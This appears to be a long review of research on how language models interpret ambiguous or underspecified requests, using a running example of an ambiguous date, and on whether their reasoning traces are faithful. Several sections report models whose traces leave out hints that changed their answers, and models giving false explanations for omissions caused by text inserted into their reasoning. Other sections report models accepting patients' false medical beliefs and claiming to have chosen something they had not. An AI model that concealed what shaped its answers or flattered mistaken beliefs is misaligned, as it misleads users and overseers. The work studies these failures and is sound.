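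An observer who has seen 0 and then 1 knows that a random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. An observer who has seen nothing also rates them equally likely, but only the first knows that the token after next will be 0. A network that stored only what it needed to predict the next token would lose that information. In the date case, a reply might begin "That's a" whichever order the user writes in, and the reading would not matter until the following word.

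Shai and colleagues found that networks keep such distinctions. In one experiment, the machine emitted two random digits, then a third that depended on whether they matched. This machine has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's internal states to the ideal belief states, then compared the distances between pairs of belief states with the distances between the network's representations of them. The two matched closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Differences in next-token predictions explained the distances between the representations much less well (R² = 0.31). The information about the belief states was spread over several layers and could not be read from any one of them.

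These machines had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that natural language would have more belief states than a network could represent without compressing them. They didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. In terms of test 4, they showed that an internal state carries the reading but didn't change that state to see whether the answer changes.

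*Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (Butkus and Kriegeskorte, 2025) responds to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's argument that networks trained on prediction can learn only associations. On that view, a network could learn that two things occur together but not what would have happened if somebody had changed one of them. Butkus and Kriegeskorte built 59,049 small artificial systems of equations, each describing how four variables depend on one another, and generated two kinds of text from them. One kind recorded noisy measurements, sometimes after an intervention that set a variable to a chosen value. The other gave correct answers to counterfactual questions, such as what the second variable would have been if the third had been 0.9.

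For 1,000 of the systems, the network was given measurements but no counterfactual answers. Its average error on counterfactual questions about them was still 0.016, compared with 0.017 for the other systems and 2.24 for always guessing the average. To answer this accurately, the network had to combine equations it had worked out from the measurements with a method it had learned from other systems.

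The researchers then trained probes to read the equations from the network's internal states. The probes read some terms almost perfectly and others correctly about half the time, compared with a third by guessing. In the example they illustrate, the researchers altered the internal state so that a probe read one term as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers shifted to those that the altered equations imply. This meets test 4, but each text began with a code that identified the system, so the network never had to work out the system from context, as a model must work out the user's date order. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude only that statistical prediction "may be sufficient" for causal models to emerge.

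Learning to predict doesn't always teach a model what causes what. *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* (2026) started from the observation that the weights of a network trained to forecast time series seemed to reveal which series influenced which. Each of the initial claims held up less well under closer testing. According to *CausalNTP* (2026), ordinary next-token prediction isn't enough to learn causal predictors when tokens come in a different order in use than in training. A user who mentions Manchester after the date, when most writers mention it before, might cause this problem.

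*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) reviews the work of Xie and colleagues and newer experiments in which Agarwal, Dalal and Misra compared small transformers with exact Bayesian calculations. It concludes that a trained network can come close to Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks, but that Xie and colleagues' proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

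Bayes' rule has a consequence that researchers can check without knowing anything about a model's internals. Before the user in the date example writes anything else, month-first has a probability of 0.70. The next sentence contains a British spelling with probability 0.125, which would lower month-first to 0.28. Otherwise, with probability 0.875, it contains none, which would raise month-first to 0.665/0.875, or 0.76. The average over the two outcomes is

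0.125 × 0.28 + 0.875 × 0.76 = 0.70

So the expected probability after new evidence must equal the current probability. This is the martingale property. If a model samples the user's next sentence many times and its average probability for month-first drifts to 0.80, it has become more confident without any new evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) call such drift introspective hallucination in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*

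Falck and colleagues gave models 50 results of a biased coin, let them generate either 25 or 100 more, and repeated this many times. Then they checked whether the average drifted by more than it would for a Bayesian reference model. Most models passed on the short runs, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent on the longer runs. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were patients' symptoms and diagnoses described in ordinary words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

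Some of the drift could come from rare slips. If a model has a 1% chance of slipping at each step, the chance of at least one slip is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short runs and on violations too large for occasional slips to explain. Their results count against the strict claim that these older models follow Bayes' rule, but less against the looser claim that a model weighs possible readings imperfectly. A network could fail the martingale test and still give "Wednesday" less probability after "colour".

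Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defend the Bayesian account in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* and extend it to prompts whose examples include intermediate steps, such as "The US has area code 1, so the answer is 2". From these examples, ChatGPT worked out that the task was to double a country's code and answered 162 for Japan. They prove that a suitably trained model's error in identifying the task shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. They argue that Falck and colleagues' findings don't refute this, because the proof assumes training data of a particular form, which commercial models may not have had. That answers the objection, but it also means we can't conclude much about commercial models from the proof.

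The order of questions can still affect a model's probability judgements. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), GPT-4o's median final estimate was 100 when the researchers first asked how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis, and 95 when they asked this last. Training may be able to remove such effects. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares fine-tuned models with a program that recommends options to a user and updates by Bayes' rule after each round. The models did just as well when the researchers shuffled the evidence from the first four rounds.

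Other tests cover more than coin tosses. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) defines the martingale property over a model's own successive answers, so it can apply even when the order of the data matters. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests for what it calls belief entrenchment by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change. Suppose models that start at 70% for month-first usually end their reasoning at 85%, and those that start at 30% usually end at 15%, whatever the user wrote. Their reasoning strengthens whichever reading they favored at the start. For the date question, a stated reading could then sound better supported at the end of a reasoning trace even though nothing in the message supports it.

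### When the latent variable is the writer

Many of the facts that help to predict a text are about its author, such as the beliefs and intentions that Andreas thinks models sometimes infer. Shai and colleagues describe different users as separate components of the process that generates the training text, and a model must work out from the context which user wrote the text. In the mixture formula, z then stands for the writer. The spelling "colour" makes a British writer more probable, and so makes a date with the day first more probable.

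A base model can also continue the text as that writer. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, in *Role play with large language models* (2023), propose describing chatbots in general this way, as playing a character. People can then use everyday words such as "believes" and "wants" about the character without claiming that the network has beliefs or wants. The network doesn't have to settle on one character. At each point in a conversation, many characters fit the text so far, and each new line rules some out.

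Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object, keeps it in mind and answers yes or no. A chatbot writes that it has thought of an object, answers the questions, and names an object that fits all its answers when the user gives up. But if the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits. So it had written answers that fit more than one object without ever choosing one.

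In the mixture formula, z is the object. Suppose that, given the answers so far, the object is a spoon with probability 0.5, a mug with probability 0.3 and a corkscrew with probability 0.2. Regenerating the reveal ten times would then produce about five spoons, three mugs and two corkscrews. A network's internal state at the reveal depends only on the text before it, so the state is the same each time. If that state had already determined that the object was a spoon, all ten would be spoons.

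The test is less informative when every reveal is the same, because at temperature 0 all ten reveals would be spoons even with the probabilities above. To show that a chatbot had chosen the spoon at the start, an experimenter would have to find the choice in the internal state before the first question and show that the later answers depended on it. The choice can be easier to establish with a reasoning model, because the object is fixed if the model writes "spoon" in its trace before the game begins and the software keeps the trace in the context.

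Likewise, if regenerating a reply to the date question sometimes gives "I assume you mean 6 May" and sometimes "I assume you mean 5 June", the model had not settled on a reading before it wrote those words. Either statement can still be accurate if the rest of the reply relies on the date it gives, because a person can make an assumption by stating it, as when a lawyer opens an argument with "I assume the contract is valid". "I've thought of something" is different because it reports an earlier event, and it is false if that event never happened.

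### The character that post-training selects

A base model may respond to a question about a date as a travel agent or a schoolteacher would, or it may write the next line of a quiz sheet. Users of an assistant expect the same helpful character every time. In his conversation with Huang, Sutskever describes post-training as the stage where developers communicate "what it is that we want it to be".

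The mixture formula allows for two ways of doing this. Post-training could raise the probability of one kind of writer, the assistant, without changing what the model predicts for each kind. Or it could change individual habits without changing which writer the model continues as. Suppose a developer trains a model only to read ambiguous dates as day-first, then asks it for a recipe. If it writes "flavour" and gives the oven temperature in Celsius, training has selected a British character. If its recipes are unchanged, it has learned only a habit about dates.

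Sutskever has also argued that the character need not resemble anyone in the training text. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he responded to the objection that a model trained to imitate people can't surpass them. He said that a good enough base model could be asked what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. The network would then have to predict a kind of writer who rarely or never appears in its training text. In-context learning failed on such unseen cases in Xie and colleagues' small networks, though their training text came from only five artificial machines and a modern model's is far more varied.

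Post-training may also change how well a model weighs possibilities. In Falck and colleagues' coin experiments, the 170-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, a base model, satisfied the martingale property more closely than GPT-3.5, which satisfied it more closely than GPT-4. They suggest that instruction tuning, a form of post-training, may explain this. The comparison is weak evidence because the three models also differ in other ways. Still, it is plausible that a model trained to answer as one confident character would give less weight to the alternatives.

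### Is weighing readings the same as assuming one?

After "colour", a model that follows the mixture formula gives month-first a probability of 0.28 and day-first 0.72, so it hasn't assumed either date order. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) contrasts this averaging over hypotheses with model selection, in which a network picks the most probable hypothesis and predicts as if it were true. Such a network would pick day-first and give "Friday" a probability close to 1. It does assume a date order, because the 0.28 probability of month-first no longer affects its answer.

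A model that weighs readings still assumes something about its users in general, even if it assumes nothing about this user's date. The invented calculation began with 70% of users putting the month first, a figure that doesn't come from the message. If it had begun with 90%, the same spelling would have lowered the probability of month-first only to 0.045/0.075, or 0.60, and "Wednesday" would still have been the likelier answer.

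A model that averages over readings still commits to one when it answers. Suppose the software draws "Wednesday", as it would in 28% of runs. With "Wednesday" in the context, the probability of the month-first reading is close to 1, so if the user then says "Put it in my calendar", the model will write 6 May. It is now acting on an assumption, and on the reading it had given the lower probability. It didn't infer 6 May, because a random draw selected that reading against the evidence. With another draw, the same model would have written 5 June, which the evidence supported.

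### Whose assumption is it?

When a clerk in a novel says "I assume you mean the sixth of May", readers attribute the assumption to the clerk, not the novelist. On the role-play account, the assumption is also the clerk's when a base model writes the line. The network has estimated what such a clerk would say, which may require estimating what the clerk would take for granted, but the network needn't take it for granted itself.

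It is harder to tell whether an assistant's interpretation belongs to the character or to the network, because an assistant's words lead to real calendar entries. Changing the character can help answer this. Suppose a model gets the same message from the same user and answers "Wednesday" as an American travel agent but "Friday" as a British one. The interpretation then belongs to the character. If the model answers "Wednesday" as every character, including the British agent, the interpretation looks like a default of the network, and perhaps one that its developers chose. To play the British agent well, the network would have had to set that default aside.

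Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue that a chatbot playing a character determined to survive could do as much harm as a person with that motive. Similarly, if the assistant character assumes a date means 6 May and the user meant 5 June, the calendar entry is wrong, whether the assumption belongs to the character or to the network.

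## What do models do when a prompt leaves something out?

A model has to assume a detail only when the request leaves it open. Researchers can create such requests by deleting details from complete ones, then compare the answers to both versions. Wen and colleagues did this for deep research agents with a framework called UNDERSPEC-DR.

The study first looked at what real users leave out. For two weeks, three junior researchers put questions from their own work to DR Tulu, one of these agents, and rewrote each question until the answer satisfied them. In 176 cases, the last version contained information that the first had lacked. The first version lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and preferences about the answer, such as its format or criteria, in 33%.

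Wen and colleagues then had a language model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, and checked the results by hand. One question asked about inhaling the drug tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. The version without scope left out the tonsillectomy. Another question named the fungus *Duddingtonia flagrans*, which became "a fungus" in the version without terminology. A further version of each question left out all these kinds of information.

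The agents were DR Tulu, Tongyi-DR and GPT-5.4, which used DR Tulu's search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers to both the complete and the stripped question on how well they met the needs expressed in the complete one. Removing everything lowered the agents' average scores by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark. Removing preferences alone usually lowered scores only slightly. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly, so the agents were still sourcing their answers properly but answering a different question. When the question left out the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

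### Ask, Assume or Unaware

Wen and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 mini sort the responses to the stripped questions into three categories, based on each agent's reasoning trace and final answer. For the date question, "Did you mean 6 May or 5 June?" would be Ask, "Reading this as 6 May, it's a Wednesday" would be Assume, and a plain "Wednesday" would be Unaware. The model's labels agreed almost perfectly with the researchers' own on about 192 responses.

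These are the shares, in per cent, for questions stripped of everything:

| Benchmark | Agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
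| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

Unaware was the most frequent category in 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, benchmark and kind of omission. The two exceptions were both DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench, where it stated an assumption in just over half of its runs. Only GPT-5.4 asked the user more than rarely.

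How often an agent stated an assumption had little to do with how much the missing information mattered. When DeepResearch Bench questions lacked only preferences, DR Tulu's average score fell only from 0.457 to 0.441, yet it stated an assumption in 38% of runs. When ResearchQA questions lacked everything, its score fell from 0.79 to 0.29, but it stated an assumption in only 13% of runs. The type of question seems to affect whether an agent states an assumption at least as much as the importance of the missing information does.

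The label "unaware" is also stronger than the evidence supports, because GPT-5.4 mini sorted the responses using only the agents' text. If an agent's internal state registered the gap but the agent wrote nothing about it, its response got the same label as one from an agent that missed the gap.

### Why the runs with a stated assumption did worse

Assume runs lost more quality than Unaware runs for three of the four kinds of omission. Stating an assumption may make answers worse, or, as Wen and colleagues suggest, the agents may have stated assumptions mostly on the harder cases. An agent may fill in an easily guessed detail correctly without comment, but it is more likely to both mention the gap and get it wrong when the detail is hard to guess.

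Suppose half the questions have a gap that is easy to guess, which costs 0.1 of the score, and half have a hard one, which costs 0.4. Suppose also that the agent states an assumption on 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, and that doing so never changes the answer. The average losses are then

Assume: (0.10 × 0.1 + 0.60 × 0.4) / 0.70 = 0.36

Unaware: (0.90 × 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.4) / 1.30 = 0.19

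The Assume runs lose almost twice as much even though the statement did nothing. The comparison also pools all agents and benchmarks, and Assume runs come disproportionately from DeepResearch Bench. It would be fairer to run one agent on the same question many times and compare the runs that stated an assumption with those that didn't. Even that would not show whether the statement affected the answer. Testing that requires changing the statement and keeping everything else the same.

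### Where the missing details came from

The agents' search queries give some evidence of how they filled the gaps. Wen and colleagues traced each token of a query to its earliest possible source, which was the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document. They counted tokens found in none of these as untraced and took them as a sign that the agent was drawing on its training. When questions lacked scope or terminology, the share of tokens from the user's question fell, and in most cases the untraced share rose. Missing preferences made no significant difference. With everything missing, the agents also jumped between aspects of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less.

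This fits the idea that agents fill gaps with learned defaults, but the measure is crude. A shorter question has fewer words to reuse, so the share of search tokens traced to it would probably fall whatever the agent did. The measure also counts correct guesses as untraced, just like wrong ones. This would include a search for "tonsillectomy" after the word had been removed from the question, even though the agent had recovered what the user meant.

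### Models that call a question ambiguous and answer it anyway

Models can often say that a question is ambiguous when asked. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which annotators marked the ambiguous questions. For example, "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on the country. In one setting, the models simply answered the questions. In another, the researchers asked them to judge whether each question was ambiguous and to list its interpretations.

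GPT-4.1 classified 75.5% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but when the task was to answer them, it asked for clarification on only 0.3%. No model asked on more than 5%. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt made clarifying questions even rarer, perhaps because the passages made the questions look answerable. Su and Cardie conclude that the models can detect the ambiguity but their answers don't reflect it. They suspect this is because training rewards direct answers, but they didn't test that explanation.

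The 75.5% figure overstates how well GPT-4.1 recognizes ambiguity, because the model also called 52% of the clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions and 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. For the open model Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 70% and 68%, so it hardly told the two kinds apart. The largest difference for any model was 24 percentage points. These are older models, and newer ones may separate the two kinds of question better.

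If a model lists several interpretations when asked, it doesn't follow that it represented them while answering, because the request itself may have prompted them. Similarly, a person who says "Wednesday" without a thought may not notice the second reading until a friend asks whether the date is ambiguous.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no correct answer however they are read. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined, and the Python expression (1).startswith("1") raises an error because numbers have no such method. Models answered 0 to the first and True to the second. In samples of 50 impossible questions for each model and subject, Du and Hu found no reply that consisted only of a refusal, although some replies acknowledged a problem. A similar question about dates is "What weekday is 31/06/2026?", which is impossible whether the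 day or the month comes first. A model that answers "Wednesday" may have treated the date as 1 July, which is a Wednesday, without saying so, or it may have produced a weekday because the question asked for one.

### Agents with a way to ask

Models ask for missing information more often when they have an explicit way to do so. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three agent benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete tasks. They ran agents on each task with and without a tool for asking the user questions. Another language model, which knew the missing details, played the user.

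Pu and colleagues kept only tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, that Claude Opus 4.5 and two other models could do, so Opus 4.5 necessarily solved every original task in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete tasks without a tool for asking questions and 78% with it, and used the tool in 73% of its attempts. GPT-5.2 solved 42% without the tool and 74% with it, and used it in 97% of its attempts. On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real software, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

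How often the same model asked questions also depended on how the prompt described the user. In 300 attempts at the MCP-Atlas tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions with the normal instructions. It asked 266 when the instructions added that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when they described the user as a busy executive. A model that answers without asking may therefore have noticed the gap but be following an instruction not to bother the user.

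*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made an incomplete version of another set of software repairs, SWE-Bench Verified, and found that agents performed up to 74% better when they interacted with the user than when they worked alone. The paper treats noticing that something is missing, asking a useful question and using the reply as separate steps, and an agent can fail at any of them.

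Pu and colleagues sort incomplete tasks by how agents perform on them, and call a task benign if the agents succeed every time. They take this success to mean that the agents reliably infer the missing information, but an agent can succeed without inferring anything. For example, if someone deletes "UK format" from a task full of dates, an agent that always puts the day first will still succeed every time.

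They also report that vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than a complete deletion. When a phrase such as "the file" replaced a file's name, agents often made confident wrong assumptions. A deletion may let them notice that something is missing and ask about it. The date question is more like the vague wording, because 05/06/2026 looks like a complete date.

### Training models to ask or to abstain

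If models rarely ask because nothing has rewarded asking, training should be able to change that. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on questions, some of them ambiguous, such as one about a company's losses that doesn't specify the year when the accompanying table covers two. Before this training, the model never asked for clarification when told simply to answer. When the prompt let it choose, it asked for clarification on 33% of the ambiguous questions in PACIFIC, a set of financial questions, and on 41% of the clear ones, so it chose worse than chance.

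Li and colleagues added two rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. One is for asking at the right time. The model gains 0.3 if it asks about a question labelled ambiguous, and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. The other depends on how much the user's reply helps:

gain = log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

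The probabilities come from a copy of the model that the training doesn't change. Suppose this copy gives "Friday" a probability of 0.3 after the date question, and 0.9 after the user replies "the fifth of June". The gain is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. A clarifying question gains nothing if the reply is useless.

After training, the model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. That is an improvement, but only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. If the test set has the same proportion, around three in five of the model's clarifying questions were about clear questions. The training also relied on labels saying which questions were ambiguous, so the model may have learned to respond to a surface sign, such as a missing year, without comparing the possible readings.

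In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) wanted models to abstain when they couldn't answer, by asking, hedging or saying "I don't know". Some of the test questions were school arithmetic problems with one necessary number removed. People identified the unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance, and took about as long over them as over the answerable ones. Reasoning models from six families abstained less reliably than people, although their prompt included a warning that information might be missing. The comparison somewhat favors people, because they only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable", whereas the models had to abstain in their own words.

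The models' reasoning traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, even though the models needed no more than about the first quarter of a trace to identify what was missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore trained small models with a reward that penalises any reasoning after the trace has settled whether information is missing. On average, abstention improved by 14.7% and the traces became 44% shorter. The models could still answer the answerable questions.

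### When the user's question takes something false for granted

Sometimes the assumption comes from the user. For example, a user might write, "The museum stays open late on Wednesdays, so how late can I visit on 5 June 2026?" The user assumes that 5 June is a Wednesday, but it is a Friday. A model that gives the late closing time bases its answer on a false presupposition.

People go along with one another's presuppositions all the time. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker argued that a conversation rests on a common ground, which is what the participants take for granted and expect one another to take for granted. David Lewis, another philosopher, described accommodation, in which a speaker presupposes something that isn't yet in the common ground and the listeners add it without objecting, as when someone mentions "my sister" to people who didn't know she had one. Accommodation keeps conversations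 short and is harmless as long as the presupposition is true.

A model can do harm by accepting a patient's mistaken belief about treatment. In *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), three cancer specialists first rated answers to 25 real patients' questions. GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5, against 3.20 for the licensed social workers' answers from the original website. But the doctors noticed that models often left patients' misconceptions uncorrected. One question was about what to expect after companions had told a 70-year-old woman with advanced lymphoma that she would get no treatment. The model's reply began "If you have decided not to pursue treatment" and went on to describe palliative care. Advanced lymphoma can be treatable, and sometimes curable. Despite the "if", the rest of the reply depends on the companions being right.

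To test whether models correct false presuppositions, Zhu and colleagues collected 994 myths about cancer and had three models write patients' questions that took them for granted. They kept the questions where the answering model had missed the false presupposition, and doctors then checked a balanced selection, which left 585. GPT-4o graded new answers to these questions and counted a presupposition as corrected only if the answer dealt with it fully. Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected the most, at 27.2%. GPT-4-Turbo, which the doctors had rated highest, corrected 15.4%, and GPT-4o corrected 5.8%. A later version of the paper, *Cancer-Myth*, reports that no model tested corrected more than 43%, including the 2025 models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet.

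These percentages don't apply to ordinary patients, because the researchers chose questions that a model had already failed on. If each of the three models wrote three questions for every myth, as the procedure specifies, it wrote about 2,980. On that assumption, GPT-4o failed on 29% of its own questions (868), and the other two models failed on 13% and 14% of theirs. Even before this selection, the questions were harder than usual, because the prompts used to generate them included examples that a model had already failed on.

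A model could get a perfect score by objecting to every question. *Cancer-Myth* therefore adds 150 benign questions to check for over-correction. Li and colleagues penalise clarifying questions about clear requests for the same reason.

The problem also occurs outside medicine. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* studied political claims and found that GPT-4o and two small open models had trouble recognising false presuppositions.

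When a model gives the museum's late closing time, it may never have worked out what day 5 June is, or it may have detected the error and gone along with the user, as a polite listener might. An experimenter can ask separately what weekday 5 June 2026 is. If the model answers "Friday", the mistake wasn't due to an inability to work out the weekday. But, as with Su and Cardie's ambiguity judgements, a model that can work out the weekday when asked may not have done so while answering about the museum.

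### What a silent "Wednesday" can show

When a model answers "Wednesday" without mentioning the date format, it may have a fixed default format, or it may have weighed both readings of the date and mentioned neither. It may also have produced a likely weekday without interpreting the date at all. One answer isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

Repeating the question helps a little. If the answers vary between identical runs, the model had not fixed an answer beforehand, as in the game of twenty questions. A model that answers "Wednesday" every time has a default in the behavioural sense, but so does the date extractor, which applies a fixed rule without considering alternatives.

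An experimenter can also add clues, such as British spelling or the flight to Manchester. If the model still says "Wednesday", the clues didn't change its answer. If it switches to "Friday", the reason could be a mere association. Behaviour can therefore rule out some accounts of what a model did, but it is much less useful for confirming one.

Asking the model afterwards is no way round this, because "6 May" is the reply that fits a conversation already containing "Wednesday".

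## Do the assumptions written in a reasoning trace shape the answer?

When a model answers only "Wednesday", an experimenter can change only the question. If the model also writes a reasoning trace, the experimenter can change sentences in the trace too. For example, a model might write, "The user puts the month first, so this is 6 May. 1 May 2026 is a Friday, so 6 May is a Wednesday," and then answer "Wednesday". The sentence about the month could be related to the answer in three ways.

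The model may compute the answer by writing the trace, reaching "Wednesday" through the words it wrote, and would then often answer differently without them. The trace may instead correctly describe a computation that happened elsewhere, if the model's layers settled on 6 May while processing the question. Or the trace may resemble reasoning because such text often comes before answers, while the answer comes from something the trace leaves out.

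| Change | Trace computes | Trace reports | Trace is decoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the reading to "day first, so 5 June" | Friday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Cut the trace before the reading and ask for an answer | Wednesday or Friday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Replace the trace with unrelated text | Wednesday or Friday | Wednesday | Wednesday |
| Add a clue to the question that moves the answer to Friday | New trace works from 5 June | New trace gives 5 June | New trace may not mention 5 June |

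Editing the trace distinguishes computing from reporting and decoration, but telling those two apart requires changing the question. Real results are less clear-cut than the table because the model's own trace is part of its input. Even if the model had already arrived at 6 May before writing anything, an edited sentence may override that result. If the answer follows the edit, this shows that the sentence can affect the answer, but not that the original sentence did.

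### Cues in the question and damage to the trace

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions to push models towards a particular answer. The cues biased the models' answers, but the reasoning traces gave plausible reasons that didn't mention the cues.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning traces of Claude models. They cut traces short, added mistakes to intermediate steps and paraphrased the text, according to *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of reasoning models. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model didn't need the rest of the trace. If it stays the same after a mistake is added, the later steps weren't relying on the altered step. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording matters as well as the meaning. Lanham and colleagues found that models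 sometimes ignored their traces entirely.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied the first method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a hint to a question, which for the date question could be "A colleague thinks it's a Friday." They then selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had probably influenced those answers. A faithful trace should mention the hint in these cases, but the models' traces did not always do so.

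Models sometimes switch answers by chance, which complicates this test. If a model answers "Friday" 30% of the time without the hint and 60% of the time with it, half of the "Friday" answers it gives with the hint would have come anyway. In those cases, a trace that doesn't mention the colleague omits nothing that affected the answer. An experimenter has to estimate that share and subtract it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models pairs of comparison questions with no planted cue. A pair might be "Is 5 June 2026 later than 6 May 2026?" and "Is 6 May 2026 later than 5 June 2026?" If a model answers yes to both, at least one of its traces supports a false answer, although each may read well by itself. They also found that models silently correct their own mistakes. A model might write in its trace that 6 May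 is a Tuesday and then answer "Wednesday", which can't have come from that step.

### Adding a thought to the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reason that appears in the trace affects the answer. They gave three open-weight reasoning models 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each request had an item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers then started the trace with a reason to leave that item out and let the model continue reasoning. For Einstein, the reason was either hostile (in effect, that the model hates humans) or mild (that pseudoscientific groups have misused his name).

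Afterwards they asked why the item was missing. Another language model judged whether the reply admitted the inserted reason as the model's own. All figures are per cent:

| Model | Item included, no insertion | Item included, hostile reason | Item included, mild reason | Admitted hostile reason | Admitted mild reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 5.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8 | 8.1 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 70.9 |
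| Qwen3-8B | 99.6 | 7.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 | 14.2 |

The traces clearly affected the answers, but the admission rates are harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues report 30,000 follow-up replies, which is the total number of answers with an inserted reason, including those that still listed the item. An answer that mentioned Einstein, for example, has no omission to explain. If all of DeepSeek-R1's admissions of the mild reason came from the 56.4% of answers that omitted the item, the rate among those answers was about 63%, not 35%. The same correction hardly changes the figures for the hostile reason.

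Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence, partly because internal patterns associated with deception and flattery became more active while the models wrote the false explanations. The models may instead have given the most likely answer to a question about a list of scientists, which is a remark about the diversity of fields. At least one model mentioned the instruction in its private trace, so that model could read it.

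Models treated the inserted text differently depending on where it appeared. When the hint was in the user's message, a model wrote that the user wanted it to exclude Lincoln, but when the same hint was in the trace, it wrote "I should avoid Lincoln." So if an experimenter inserts "The user puts the day first" in a trace, the model will probably treat that interpretation as its own. But the inserted text in this experiment was an instruction to omit something, and a model may follow an instruction without drawing any conclusion from it. "The user puts the day first" is a premise, and the model still has to infer the answer, Friday, from it.

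### A trace against new evidence

In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) took questions with supporting passages and wrote a second version of each passage that led to a different answer, for example by changing the birthplace of the comedian Jimmy Fallon. A model wrote its trace from one version, and the researchers replaced that version with the other before the model answered.

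The researchers collected the answer in two ways. In continuation, they put the old trace back into the model's thinking, ended the thinking there, and had the model answer immediately. In a separate call, they sent a new request with the trace in the user's message, followed by the current passage.

Under continuation, every model repeated the outdated conclusion in most conflicts (65.6% to 87.0%). On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two paragraphs, gpt-oss-20b followed the current passage in 24.0% of conflicts under continuation and 78.0% in a separate call, given the same traces and passages. In both set-ups, removing the trace lowered the model's accuracy by 4.7 points when trace and passage agreed. A test that only deletes traces would therefore have missed the difference between the set-ups.

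In two of the three models tested both ways, most of the gap came from the order of the text, because the passage came before the trace under continuation and after it in the separate call. Models also followed the current passage in most conflicts when they were allowed to reason again, but not when they were only told to verify the trace. In ordinary chat, a reasoning model usually writes a new trace after each message, so if a user adds that they always put the day first, the model is more likely to drop "6 May" than these continuation figures suggest.

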